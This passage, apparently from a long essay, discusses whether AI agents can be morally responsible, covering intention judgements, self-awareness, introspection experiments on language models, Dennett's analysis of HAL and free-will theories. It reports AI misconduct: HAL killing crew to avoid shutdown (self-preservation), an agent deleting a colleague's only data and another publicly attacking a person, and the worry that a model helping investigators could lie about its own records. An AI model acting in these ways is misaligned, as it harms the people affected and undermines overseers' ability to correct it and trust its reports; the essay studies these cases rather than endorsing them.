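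| Coherence | Contradicts itself | Mostly coherent, with lapses | Reasons consistently across contexts |

The average of the five scores places the agent at one of five levels. An average below 1 is level 0, from 1 up to 2 is level 1, from 2 up to 3 is level 2, from 3 up to 3.6 is level 3, and 3.6 or above is level 4. Chiappetta and Mahari want human oversight to increase with the level, and they suggest that developers could keep many systems at level 1 or 2.

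They have not yet tried the test on a real system. Their only example is an imaginary assistant that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer. They place it at about 3.0 but don't give separate scores for the components. At that level, they say, the lawyer might have to approve important clauses. They also warn that a system could simulate these traits under evaluation without showing them reliably in use. If independent evaluators could not reproduce one another's scores, they say, the test would need revision.

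Averaging the component scores may suit decisions about oversight, but it can hide a low score that matters for judging fault. An agent that scored 0 on foresight and 4 on every other component would average 3.2 and reach level 3, yet an agent with no foresight could hardly have known that Maria would lose her data. Investigators would learn more from the separate scores than from the level.

### How moral judgement affects talk of intention

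Even good evidence of intent has to convince people, and their judgements of intention do not follow the formal definitions very closely. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) devised a story about a company chairman who approves a new programme because it will make money. The chairman knows that the programme will harm the environment in one version and help it in the other. In both versions, he says that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit.

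Knobe told the story to 78 people, each of whom heard one version. As he later summarised the results, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% said that he helped it intentionally. Under the definition that separates aims from side effects, neither the harm nor the help was intentional, because the chairman would have approved the programme without that effect.

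*Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) reports the same difference in a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany, so it isn't limited to a small group of Americans. Of those who read the harmful version of the story, 90.5% called the harm intentional, while 7.5% of those who read the helpful version called the help intentional. The strength of the effect varied with gender, migration background and whether the person was a manager, but not with personality.

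Philosophers disagree about whether these answers are a mistake. Knobe thinks moral judgement is part of the ordinary concept of acting intentionally. Others think people infer more about the chairman's attitudes from what he says, or that their wish to blame him distorts their answers. On any of these views, someone who calls an act intentional may be expressing disapproval as well as describing the person's aim. If an agent deleted Maria's folder only to free space, people might still say it intentionally destroyed her work once they heard how much she had lost.

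### Putting humans and machines in the same story

Psychologists and philosophers have compared how people judge humans and machines by changing only who acts in a story. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer gave 513 people a story in which an agent knowingly risks causing serious harm. The agent was a human, a group such as a company, or an AI-controlled robot, and the harm either happened or did not. Participants rated how wrong the act was, how much blame the agent deserved, and whether the agent knew of the risk and wanted to inflict harm.

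Participants gave fairly similar ratings to all three kinds of agent. Stuart and Kneer also let them say that the robot "knew" of the risk only as a figure of speech, as someone might say that a car doesn't want to start, but participants were generally unwilling to choose that option. Oddly, they blamed the robot less when the harm happened than when it did not. Stuart and Kneer suspect that people were reluctant to let the humans behind the robot escape blame once someone had been hurt.

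*Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021) reports a related experiment in which Kneer and Stuart gave 347 people a story about an AI system that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser, and varied how sophisticated the system was. Participants who thought it could recognise the risk blamed it more, and the more sophisticated it was, the more blame they shifted to it from its human user. A company might therefore attract less blame by describing the same software as a mind rather than a tool.

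Other studies suggest that blaming a machine means something different from blaming a person. Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha (2021) ran two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 people. Participants blamed AI systems and humans to a similar degree for the same task and expected both to justify their decisions. But they assigned humans more of the kind of responsibility that involves future duties and obligations.

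*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima et al., 2021) reports two studies with a total of 3,559 participants. People wanted to punish automated agents for harm even though they attributed hardly any mental states to them. They did not believe that the punishment would deter anyone or give the wrongdoer what it deserved. They were also unwilling to let the agents own assets or be physically independent, although agents with neither would be hard to fine or imprison.

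These answers may simply be inconsistent, but participants might have used "punish" to express anger or to insist that someone respond to the harm. If they used it that way, a wish to punish is poor evidence that they believed the machine acted with intent.

In a later study by Kneer and Markus Christen, published in 2024, people in the United States, Japan and Germany read about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants in all three countries were quite willing to hold the weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved.

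All these experiments use short stories that tell participants what the machine knew or did. Real observers have to work that out from incomplete evidence, and their answers may have consequences for someone they know. People who now use AI agents every day may also judge them differently from people who were imagining a robot in 2021.

### Juries, users and investigators

Jurors could see too much intent in an agent that caused terrible harm, particularly after hearing a vivid passage of its reasoning. It might help to ask them what the agent was trying to achieve and what information it used before they hear how badly the victim suffered. Jurors who are convinced that machines cannot intend anything could also see too little intent, and might ignore evidence that the agent searched for Maria's backups after deleting the folder. That evidence would matter even if only humans were on trial,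 because it bears on what the operator should have noticed.

Users can make similar mistakes. If Maria's employer decides that the agent was malicious, it may replace the model and keep the vague instruction that led to the deletion. If the employer treats the deletion as a random fault, it may give the agent the same permissions again. In either case, the employer should save the agent's records before asking the agent to explain itself, because the agent may then add an apology or a new account of what happened to its memory files.

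Professional investigators can also have too many records to read themselves. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked on the Hugging Face investigation. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the records, although it was one of the models involved. They considered AI agents unreliable at this work but did not have time to read everything themselves. They did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have detected a lie. Checking a random sample by hand would help catch ordinary errors but could easily miss a rare, important omission.

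According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators not only to reconstruct events but also to ask how an agent's reasoning developed, whether the agent would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Answering the question about other circumstances requires rerunning the agent, so the developer would have to keep the model and its surroundings in working order after the incident. An inquiry on this scale could take weeks or months, and METR suggests publishing the basic facts sooner.

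## Self-awareness and why responsibility may need it

When investigators ask an AI agent why it deleted a folder, they assume that it can recognise the deletion as its own act and report what led to it. The fourth premise, that a responsible agent must be aware of itself, requires something like this. "Self-awareness" has at least four meanings, and the evidence that AI agents are self-aware varies a lot between them.

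### Four kinds of self-awareness

The simplest kind of self-awareness is having a model of oneself. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, stores its width and remaining battery charge, and uses them to decide whether it can fit under a sofa and still get back to its charger.

Thinking of oneself as "I" requires more than this. The philosopher John Perry illustrated the point in 1979 with a story about following a trail of sugar on a supermarket floor. He pushed his trolley round the aisles, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell them they were making a mess. The trail got thicker with each lap, but he never caught up. Eventually he realised that he was the one spilling the sugar. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and that belief was about him, but it only made him look for someone else. He stopped and straightened his own sack once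 he could think "I am making a mess".

Someone can also know their own mental states, as when a woman notices that she is angry before she has said anything. Philosophers call this introspection. Perry's shopper could introspect, since he knew what he believed and wanted, but he did not know that he was the culprit.

Felt self-consciousness is the experience of being aware of oneself, such as the discomfort of realising that everyone in the room is watching. It requires phenomenal consciousness, whereas the other three might exist in a system that feels nothing.

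Rosenbloom defines self-awareness as understanding oneself. An agent must be able to sense itself, have a model of itself and sense how the two are related. This requires more than the vacuum cleaner's stored measurements. The shopper lacked something close to it, because he had not connected his idea of the messy shopper with himself. "Sensing" means only that information becomes available to the agent, so the definition does not require felt experience. The understanding can also be minimal, so an agent might meet the definition while knowing little about its own mental states. In 2023 Rosenbloom thought that basic language models had at most "pseudo-awareness", in that what they had learned let them write as if they understood themselves.

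### Why responsibility might require them

A model of itself helps an agent know what else it could do. For example, a lifeguard who does not know how well she can swim cannot judge whether she could make a rescue.

The argument that responsibility requires first-person thought starts from people's awareness of their own acts. Someone who drums their fingers without realising it, as in Anscombe's example, is not doing so intentionally. We would not normally blame them for the noise unless they ought to have noticed what they were doing.

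Human introspection can be unreliable, even though people seem to need it to explain their reasons to others. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, yet none of them mentioned position as a reason. We would still hold them responsible for their choices, so responsibility can require no more than a rough knowledge of one's own aims and beliefs.

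Felt self-consciousness matters mainly to arguments about guilt and punishment, which concern what blame is for.

### Dennett's conditions of personhood

In *Conditions of Personhood*, Dennett (1976) examined six conditions that philosophers had proposed for being a person, in the sense of someone who has rights and is accountable for their acts. On these conditions, a person:

1. is rational;
2. has beliefs, desires or other mental states that people can ascribe to it;
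3. is something towards which others take a particular stance;
4. can take such a stance in return;
5. can communicate in language;
6. is conscious in some special way, which many philosophers take to be self-consciousness.

The first three conditions together amount to being an intentional system, which is an undemanding requirement. Dennett argued that each of the other three builds on those before it.

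The fourth condition is the first to require higher-order states. To take the intentional stance towards someone, a being must have beliefs or desires about their beliefs and desires, which makes it a second-order intentional system. A dog that wants its supper has a first-order desire. If it wants its owner to believe that there is a burglar outside, its desire is second-order. If it wants its owner to believe that it wants to go out, its desire is third-order, because it is about a belief about a desire.

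Dennett discusses a real dog that whimpered for the chair her owner was sitting in, then scratched at the front door. When he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. This looks like a third-order intention, but the dog may have learned that scratching makes him walk to the door, in which case she needs no beliefs about his beliefs. The best evidence of such an intention would be a new kind of deception that her past experience with him could not explain.

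MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the agent wanted to change what readers believed about him, it had a second-order aim. But the model may only have learned from human quarrels what people tend to write after a rejection. Dennett, however, counts some birds as second-order systems even though they act by rigid instinct. These birds pretend to have a broken wing to draw a predator away from the nest, and he counts them because we explain the trick by the false belief it produces. Many AI agents would qualify by that standard.

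For the fifth condition, Dennett used the philosopher Paul Grice's account of meaning. When a man tells his wife that their daughter has broken the china, he intends her to believe it, to recognise that he intends this, and to believe it partly because she recognises his intention. If he just leaves the pieces for her to find, he also wants her to believe it, but she doesn't need to realise that he does, so he has not told her anything. Communication in this sense requires third-order intentions.

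Dennett thought that programmers in 1976 did not communicate with computers by getting the machine to recognise what they intended, since a program ran whether or not the machine did. It is less clear that this is true of AI agents, which often have to work out what a vague instruction was meant to achieve.

The sixth condition connects self-awareness with responsibility. Dennett follows Anscombe in holding that people are responsible for an intentional act only if they were aware of it under the relevant description. Otherwise they have no special authority to say what they were trying to do, and there is no particular reason to ask them. Only someone who can exchange reasons can be argued out of a course of action. Dennett allows for negligence in a note, saying that people can be responsible for things they should have noticed because these are foreseeable results of acts they were aware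 of.

Dennett did not claim that meeting the six conditions is enough to make someone a person. He thought that no actual being satisfies them perfectly and that any pass mark would be arbitrary. He also thought that if we have evidence that somebody freely and knowingly did wrong, we have grounds to doubt that they are a person. Taken literally, this would undermine blame in the cases where people are most confident of it. It seems more plausible that someone can do something that was a bad idea and still be rational enough to answer for it.

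### Wanting to have a desire

Harry Frankfurt gave a more exact account of this kind of self-evaluation in 1971. He compared two drug addicts. One hates his addiction and wants not to act on his desire for the drug. The other takes the drug without caring which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt called the second man a "wanton" and thought that animals and small children are wantons too.

On Frankfurt's view, a person can have second-order volitions, which means wanting a particular desire to be the one they act on. Wanting to have a desire is not enough, since somebody might want to crave heroin to find out what it feels like, without wanting to take any. The unwilling addict has a second-order volition even though he fails to act on it.

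Dennett thinks second-order volitions require self-consciousness, because acting on them means treating oneself as one would another person. Someone trying to become more patient argues with herself, sets herself rewards and asks what is really making her angry. Taking a pill to remove the anger would not show this ability, because the pill would bypass her reasoning.

Some agents can edit their own instructions, and Rathbun may itself have added some of the lines in its personality file. Such an edit is more like a person writing a reminder than taking a pill, because it works through text that the model reads. But the edit alone does not show that the agent wanted different desires, since the model may have added a line only because such files often contain one. Better evidence would be that the agent noticed it was giving in to critics, judged that it should not, changed the file for that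 reason and later checked whether the change had worked.

Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that a second-order desire is only another desire, so it is unclear why it should represent the person better than the desire it opposes. A third-order desire would raise the same question. The objection matters for AI agents because a developer could train a model to approve of whatever else training had made it want.

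### Did HAL commit murder?

Dennett applied these ideas to a fictional machine in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, an essay he drafted in 1996 that the MIT Press Reader republished in 2020. HAL is the computer that runs a spaceship in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. When HAL learns that the astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole plan to disconnect it, it kills Poole and three hibernating crew members. Bowman survives and disconnects HAL.

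Dennett began with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that had just beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in one game. He thought Deep Blue deserved the credit for the win because its designers did not find the winning moves, just as Kasparov's teachers do not win his games. But he thought it could not deserve blame, because cheating was "literally unthinkable" to it and a machine that can only play chess has no other way to do wrong. A human grandmaster might be to blame for refusing to lose on purpose to save somebody's life, but Deep Blue had no information about people's lives.

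Dennett considered higher-order intentionality necessary for moral responsibility, and saw little sign of it in Deep Blue. Even if the program had known about the wider world, it would have needed to monitor and criticise its own thinking to be responsible. It avoided searching the same line of play twice, but its designers had fixed that policy, and it could not notice or change its own habits.

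HAL seems to be self-aware. It says it has never seen anything quite like this before, so it notices that it is facing something new and doesn't merely react. It complains that it cannot put certain suspicions out of its mind. Near the end it assures Dave that it still has "the greatest enthusiasm and confidence in the mission", which could be sincere or a desperate ploy. Dennett thinks that any being that can mean such a statement must also be able to say it without meaning it.

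A real language model could easily produce such remarks, but Arthur C. Clarke's novel also tells readers what HAL was aware of.

Dennett thought HAL would also need to know enough about human life to have some empathy, but only a little, since people blame plenty of men who are bad at imagining what others feel. He estimated that writing this knowledge into a computer by hand would take hundreds of person-centuries, so he expected that a robot would have to learn it during a kind of childhood, as researchers at MIT then hoped their robot Cog would. He considered the childhood only a practical requirement. Engineers could copy the finished mind as easily as a compact disc, and a machine with the same capacities and an invented past would have the same moral standing. Language models have since learned a great deal about human life from text, without a body or a childhood, so Dennett's forecast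 now looks too pessimistic. Researchers still disagree about how much of that knowledge amounts to understanding.

Dennett then considered what might excuse HAL:

- **Insanity:** HAL may have had states that worked like emotions, and the stress of the mission or a damaged component may have disturbed them.
- **Brainwashing:** HAL's training may have left it unable to think for itself, in the sense of responding to new evidence and argument.
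- **Ignorance:** HAL may not have understood that the astronauts could reverse the disconnection.
- **Duress:** HAL faced what it took to be the end of its existence, and we do not usually expect people to give up their lives.

As HAL's imaginary lawyer, Dennett would rely mostly on the threat to HAL, and would add that HAL may have believed the mission would fail without it. This is a reasonable defence for resisting Bowman, but a much less convincing one for killing the three crew members who were asleep, and human fanatics also believe that their mission matters more than anything else. Still, we would not consider excuses like these for a faulty lift, because they apply only to something that could have been guilty without them.

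### The first-person argument

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, tried to identify exactly why people resist the idea of a responsible machine. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. A responsible agent must have control over its acts and be suitably aware of what it is doing.
2. An AI system could have the necessary control, and could represent whether an act is wrong, what will follow from it and what the alternatives are.
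3. The agent must also be aware of the act as one that it is performing itself.
4. Information about the world that does not already include this first-person awareness cannot supply it.
5. People usually assume that first-person awareness requires consciousness, and doubt that machines are conscious.

They conclude that the possibility of responsible machines depends on what first-person awareness turns out to require.

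The first premise combines the control and knowledge conditions. For Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller, an agent can meet both without consciously thinking about the act at the time. An absent-minded driver who gets home safely, for example, was aware of the other cars in the relevant sense, because information about them was guiding his driving and he could easily have recalled it.

The second premise is less secure. According to Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller, representing whether an act is wrong requires only a function that pairs acts and circumstances with moral verdicts. A long list of forbidden acts would meet this requirement, and a critic can reasonably ask whether a machine with such a list understands why any of the acts is wrong. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller reply that the language model GPT-3 could already hold intelligible conversations, so some machines may be able to hold moral conversations.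 Current models converse far better than GPT-3, but the reply was never very strong, because Ned Block's imaginary lookup table would also converse fluently.

To support the third premise, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller describe Marta, who takes a substance that changes the colour of her nose if she has COVID-19. Bad lighting hides the change, so she goes to the cinema. A neighbour shouts that Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19. Suppose she doesn't realise that she is the Marta the neighbour means. She then knows that Marta is doing something wrong, but not that she herself is, so Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think she is not responsible.

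The example is a little strained, since most people who heard their own name would check. Perry's shopper is a more natural example, because nobody would blame him for carrying on before he had reason to suspect his own trolley. Negligent people usually have this kind of self-awareness too. The babysitter who forgets about an allergy does not realise that she is serving dangerous food, but she knows that she is the one serving it.

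For the fourth premise, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller adapt an argument by the philosopher David Lewis. Two robots, C3PO and R2D2, know every fact about their surroundings that one could write in a book, including that R2D2 is beeping and C3PO is talking. It seems C3PO could know all this and still not know which robot it is.

A real agent gets more than a book of facts, because it also acts and receives the results. Suppose an agent finds that process 4127 is filling a disk with files, and starts writing a complaint to whoever runs it. It then discovers that the process is a script it started itself, so it stops the script and abandons the complaint. This is very like what happened to the shopper. If first-person thought consists in the way information guides one's own behaviour, the agent has some of it. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller deny that a name or tag attached to a system can provide first-person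 awareness, but the label matters here because of what the agent does with it.

Some philosophers, including Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, deny that first-person representation is a special kind. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller acknowledge that if this is right, the intuition against responsible machines is probably unjustified.

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller offer the fifth premise, which is about ordinary people, as speculation. A 2007 survey they cite fits poorly with it. Respondents attributed a great deal of agency to God but almost no capacity for experience, so they did not assume that an agent must have feelings. Participants in Stuart and Kneer's later experiments also blamed robots about as much as humans, which suggests that resistance to blaming robots may be weaker than philosophers suppose.

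Whether first-person awareness requires consciousness is a separate question. Some philosophers explain it by conscious experience, but Sebastián has proposed that it comes from the role certain states play in keeping an organism in existence. On his account, current AI agents would probably lack first-person awareness because they do not maintain themselves, but he sees no reason why a machine could not do so.

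*Artificial Intelligence Systems, Responsibility and Agential Self-Awareness* (Farina, 2022) also argues that an agent develops first-person representations through an awareness of a self, so we cannot settle whether machines could be responsible without an account of what a self is. This view would be hard to apply to Rathbun, whose operator switched between models while the files stayed the same, because we would have to decide which of the models or files, if any, the agent's "I" refers to.

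### Can language models describe their own behaviour?

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues tested whether a model can describe habits it was never told about. They trained some GPT-4o models to choose gambles and others to choose safe options, without ever describing the choices as risky or cautious. The models trained to gamble later described themselves with words such as "bold", while the others described themselves as cautious. In another experiment, models that had learned to write insecure code rated their own code as less secure.

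These results suggest that the models had a fairly accurate picture of themselves. The results are weaker evidence of introspection, because training may have changed the models' choices and self-descriptions together, without the descriptions drawing on any internal information about the choices.

In 2025, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested 21 publicly available models for introspection more directly. They asked each model which sentences were grammatical and separately measured the probability it assigned to those sentences. If a model has special access to its own workings, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. The answers matched the models' own probabilities no better, which counts against introspection, at least about grammar.

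### Planting a thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested introspection by changing a model's internal states and asking what it noticed. He required four things of a genuine report. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not simply infer the state from what it has already written, and it must recognise the state before reporting it.

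The last requirement rules out an easy way to succeed by accident. If researchers make a model more likely to produce the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" without having noticed anything. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model detected an unusual thought, so it had to answer yes or no before naming one.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations while Claude models read "Tell me about" followed by a word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average for other words to get numbers that represented the concept. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into its mind, added the numbers for one concept to its activations and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently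 reported a thought before naming the right concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never claimed to detect a thought. If its true false-alarm rate were 3%, it would have only about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of producing none in 100 trials, so random guessing cannot easily explain the successes. Planting a concept also did not increase the number of yes answers to unrelated questions, so the successes were not due to a general tendency to say yes.

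But the model failed more often than it succeeded. After Lindsey planted "ocean", the model in one reply denied having any planted thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". It did much worse when he didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Just 2 of 50 replies then suggested that it had noticed the planted concept. Lindsey also warns that the model may invent details when it describes what a planted thought is like. His experiments concern introspection, and he did not try to test for felt experience.

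*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up study, grades strictly what counts as reporting a thought. A model that claims to detect a volcano does not pass, because it may be describing a volcano rather than a thought about one.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar ability in Qwen-32B, a model from a different developer. They planted concepts while the model read an earlier part of the text and asked about them later. The model almost always denied that anything had happened, but its middle layers contained clear signs of detection, which faded in the last few layers. When the model was given a document beforehand arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate at which it reported detecting a planted concept rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

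Qwen-32B could also partly tell nine concepts apart. With the document, its answers carried 1.05 bits of information, about a third of the 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) needed to choose perfectly among nine equally likely concepts. Given these results, a model's denial that it can introspect is poor evidence that it can't, since the denial may depend on the text it has been given about machines like itself.

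### Recognising an output as one's own

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on whether a model can recognise an act as its own. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the record as if Claude had said it, and asked whether it had meant to say it. Claude replied that the word was an accident. But when he also planted the concept of bread in its activations before that point, Claude accepted the word as intended and gave an explanation for it. The text was the same in both cases, so the model relied partly on its earlier internal states and not only on how odd the word looked.

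A person asked about a slip of the tongue might do something similar. But Claude's answer was wrong in the second case, because it claimed as its own a word that Lindsey had written. The same check would also be of limited use to an agent like Rathbun, because after a change of model, the new model cannot learn from its own internal states what the old one intended.

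## Control, reasons and origins: human responsibility compared with AI agents

An AI agent could recognise an act as its own and still have had no control over it. A woman who knocks over a vase during a seizure may know afterwards that she broke it, but nobody blames her. The fifth premise therefore requires control guided by reasons. Philosophers disagree about how sensitive to reasons an agent has to be, and about whether it matters that someone else gave the agent its way of weighing reasons.

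### Responding to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza discuss a kind of case that Harry Frankfurt invented. Suppose a man plans to shoot the mayor, and somebody has secretly put a device in his brain that will force him to shoot if he wavers. He never wavers, so the device does nothing. He could not have avoided shooting the mayor, yet he seems as much to blame as any other assassin. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that responsibility doesn't require the ability to do otherwise. They argue that it depends on the process that actually produced the act, in this case the man's ordinary deliberation, and on how that process would have responded to other reasons.

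Fischer and Ravizza set a higher standard for recognising reasons than for acting on them. The process that produces an action must recognise reasons in a pattern that other people can understand, and some of those reasons must be moral. Suppose the AI agent that deleted Maria's survey data would have spared the only copy of 50 answers but not the only copy of 5,000. It would be responding to a reason of sorts, but the pattern would make no sense without further explanation. For acting on reasons, they require only one possible situation in which the process would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it. They think that someone who can act on one such reason can act on others, even if he is too weak-willed to do so.

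Alfred Mele objected that this requirement is too lenient. He imagined a man whose fear of open spaces keeps him from attending his daughter's wedding next door. The man would leave the house if it caught fire, so he meets the requirement, but it seems harsh to blame him for missing the wedding.

The process must also be the agent's own. For Fischer and Ravizza, this means that the agent has come to see itself as the source of its behaviour and as a fair target for praise and blame, and has good evidence for this view. Children usually learn to see themselves this way from how their parents react to them.

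*Against Coercion* (2026) applies this account to language models. It claims that current models are arguably somewhat responsive to reasons, because they could not handle demanding conversations without tracking what their users want. But the paper uses a weaker standard, which requires only that an agent would recognise and act on a sufficient reason in at least one alternative situation. Fischer and Ravizza rejected this standard in 1998 because it would be met even by a man who kills ferry passengers with a sabre and would stop only if he saw one of them smoking a particular kind of pipe.

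The paper also asks why a system that can respond to other people's reasons could not respond to its own. This assumes that the system has reasons of its own, which someone who rejects the second premise would deny. The paper points out that a model can analyse reasons at length and do nothing. So when an agent does act, we need to know whether its analysis guided the act, and a sensible discussion of the reasons is not enough to show this.

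### Grasping moral reasons

An AI agent could respond well to reasons of cost and speed but be unable to recognise that harming someone is a reason to stop. Susan Wolf described a human version of this in 1987. In her example, JoJo is raised at the side of his father, a sadistic dictator, and grows up to imprison and torture people for trivial offences. He does what he wants and approves of wanting it, but Wolf doubts that he is responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong.

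Wolf argues that responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. On her view, a woman so kind that she could not have ignored a drowning child still deserves credit for saving the child, but JoJo does not deserve blame if he could not have known better. An AI agent that could not cause harm because it understood why harm is bad might likewise deserve credit.

In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), R. Jay Wallace argues that responsible agents must be able to grasp and apply moral reasons and control their behaviour by them. He also distinguishes excuses from exemptions. A bus passenger who treads on someone's foot because another passenger pushed him has an excuse for this one act. A toddler is exempt from blame in general because she does not yet have the abilities that responsibility requires. An AI agent that reasonably mistook Maria's folder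 for temporary files might have an excuse for deleting it. If it could not understand why anybody's work matters, it would be exempt.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models respond to reasons at all. A model calculates the probability of each possible next word and then picks one partly at random. Keshet argues that this calculation fully describes how the model works, so reasons do not guide its outputs, and that picking a word at random is not a decision. The point about randomness seems right, since adding randomness to a machine doesn't give it any control. But the rest of the argument has the same weakness as the objection that an AI system is only running an algorithm, because a model's outputs could be correctly described both as the result of calculations and as responses to reasons.

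### List's three conditions for free will

List also uses the difference between levels of description to argue that an AI system could have free will. He holds that free will requires belief-desire agency, alternative possibilities to choose from, and causal control over the resulting acts.

Unlike Fischer and Ravizza, List thinks a free agent must be able to do otherwise. Martin Luther supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when the Church asked him to take back his criticism. Dennett took this as an example of a free choice without alternatives. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but not without abandoning his values, which he was unwilling to do.

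For causal control, List asks whether a mental state made the difference to an act. It did if both of these statements are true:

1. Without that state, the person would not have performed the act.
2. With that state, the person would also have performed the act in other, similar circumstances.

If List raises his arm in a committee because he intends to vote yes, his intention passes this test. The exact state of his neurons is too specific to pass it, because he would have raised his arm even if a few of them had fired differently.

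Investigators could apply this test by rerunning the agent that deleted Maria's folder. If it deletes the folder whenever it needs space, and only then, its goal of freeing space made the difference. If it has the same goal in every rerun but rarely deletes the folder, the goal fails the second part of the test, and chance explains more of what happened. So how far Keshet's argument about randomness applies depends on the act.

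A common objection is that a computer running a deterministic algorithm can only do one thing, because the same model, text and random numbers always produce the same output. List answers that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. Suppose many different patterns of numbers inside a model all count as the same beliefs and goals. Some of these patterns lead the agent to delete a folder, while others lead it to compress the folder. Each pattern allows only one result, but the beliefs and goals allow both. List thinks the alternatives at the level of beliefs and goals are the ones that matter for free will.

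Some philosophers will reply that the agent had only one of those patterns at the time, so it could not have done anything else. List would say that the same may be true of human brains, and that economists and historians still have to treat people as choosing between options to explain what they do. But his answer makes it rather easy for something to have alternatives. A rolling die has six possible results if we ignore its exact motion, so free agents must differ from dice mainly in meeting the other two conditions.

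List does not attribute free will to a chess program, because a simpler description that mentions no choices explains its behavior just as well. He also does not require a free agent to be conscious or unpredictable. For example, his friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, but the order is still up to him. However, he thinks moral responsibility requires the capacity for moral thought as well as free will. He thinks great apes probably have free will but largely lack this capacity.

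### Four people whom others may excuse

Human cases can show how much control and moral understanding people demand in practice before holding someone responsible. In 1987 Kenneth Parks, a Canadian, drove about 23 kilometres to the home of his wife's parents, killed her mother and seriously injured her father. A jury acquitted him because of evidence that he was sleepwalking, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal in 1992. The drive required considerable skill, so complicated behaviour that looks purposeful does not prove that someone is in control.

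An AI agent may act without felt awareness, as a sleepwalker does, but it can often change its plan when somebody tells it that a folder holds the only copy of a colleague's work. A sleepwalker is largely unable to respond to new reasons, and explaining to Parks what he was doing would probably not have stopped him.

A young child can respond to reasons but does so unevenly. English common law treated children under seven as incapable of crime, and presumed the same of children between seven and fourteen unless the prosecution proved that the child knew the act was wrong. A nine-year-old may know that stealing is wrong but not see that keeping a lost wallet is much the same. She may also break a rule she knows well if an older child insists.

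Psychopaths usually know the rules but show little concern for other people. In 1995 James Blair asked patients in British high-security hospitals whether various acts would still be wrong if the person in charge allowed them. Most people think talking in class would then be fine but hitting another child would not. The psychopaths in his study did not make this distinction. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave prisoners a similar task, but told them in advance how many of the acts most people consider wrong even without a rule. This meant the prisoners could not do well by condemning everything. Their total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. So psychopaths may understand that an act is wrong but not care.

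If psychopaths cannot grasp moral reasons, Wallace's account exempts them from moral responsibility. Attributionists such as Scanlon would blame them anyway, because their acts express contempt for other people. Courts generally punish them, and the Model Penal Code's insanity defence does not cover an abnormality that shows only in repeated criminal or antisocial conduct.

The insanity defence in much of the English-speaking world comes from the case of Daniel M'Naghten, who shot the prime minister's secretary in 1843, apparently mistaking him for the prime minister. A jury found him insane, and the House of Lords then asked the judges to state the law. Under the rule they gave, now called the M'Naghten rule, a defendant has a defence if disease of the mind left him unaware of what he was doing or that it was wrong.

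In England, "wrong" in the M'Naghten rule means against the law. In 1952 Windle, who had given his wife a fatal dose of aspirin, told the police that he supposed they would hang him for it. The court held that, despite his mental illness, he knew his act was wrong. Most current AI agents would have difficulty using this defence, since they can usually explain that destroying a colleague's data is wrong and may be illegal. But the M'Naghten rule concerns only what defendants knew, while the Model Penal Code also excuses those whose illness left them without substantial capacity to obey the law. An agent that correctly calls an act wrong, then performs it because a user insists, looks more like a defendant who lacked that capacity.

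### Can language models pick out what matters morally?

Experiments can partly test how well models understand moral reasons. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) gave 12 published moral stories to six language models and to ordinary people, and asked which features of each mattered morally and why. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs. They judged four of the models significantly better than the humans at identifying the relevant features, and none worse.

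The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios with the important facts scattered among irrelevant ones. This time three models did significantly worse than the humans and none did better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score, −0.35 on a scale where 0 means as good as the human answers. This is a modest gap, equivalent to winning about 41% of comparisons with a human answer (1 / (1 + e⁰·³⁵) ≈ 0.41). The comparison also favoured the humans, because the researchers used the best human answer to each scenario but the first answer from each model. Professional philosophers did no better than the other humans.

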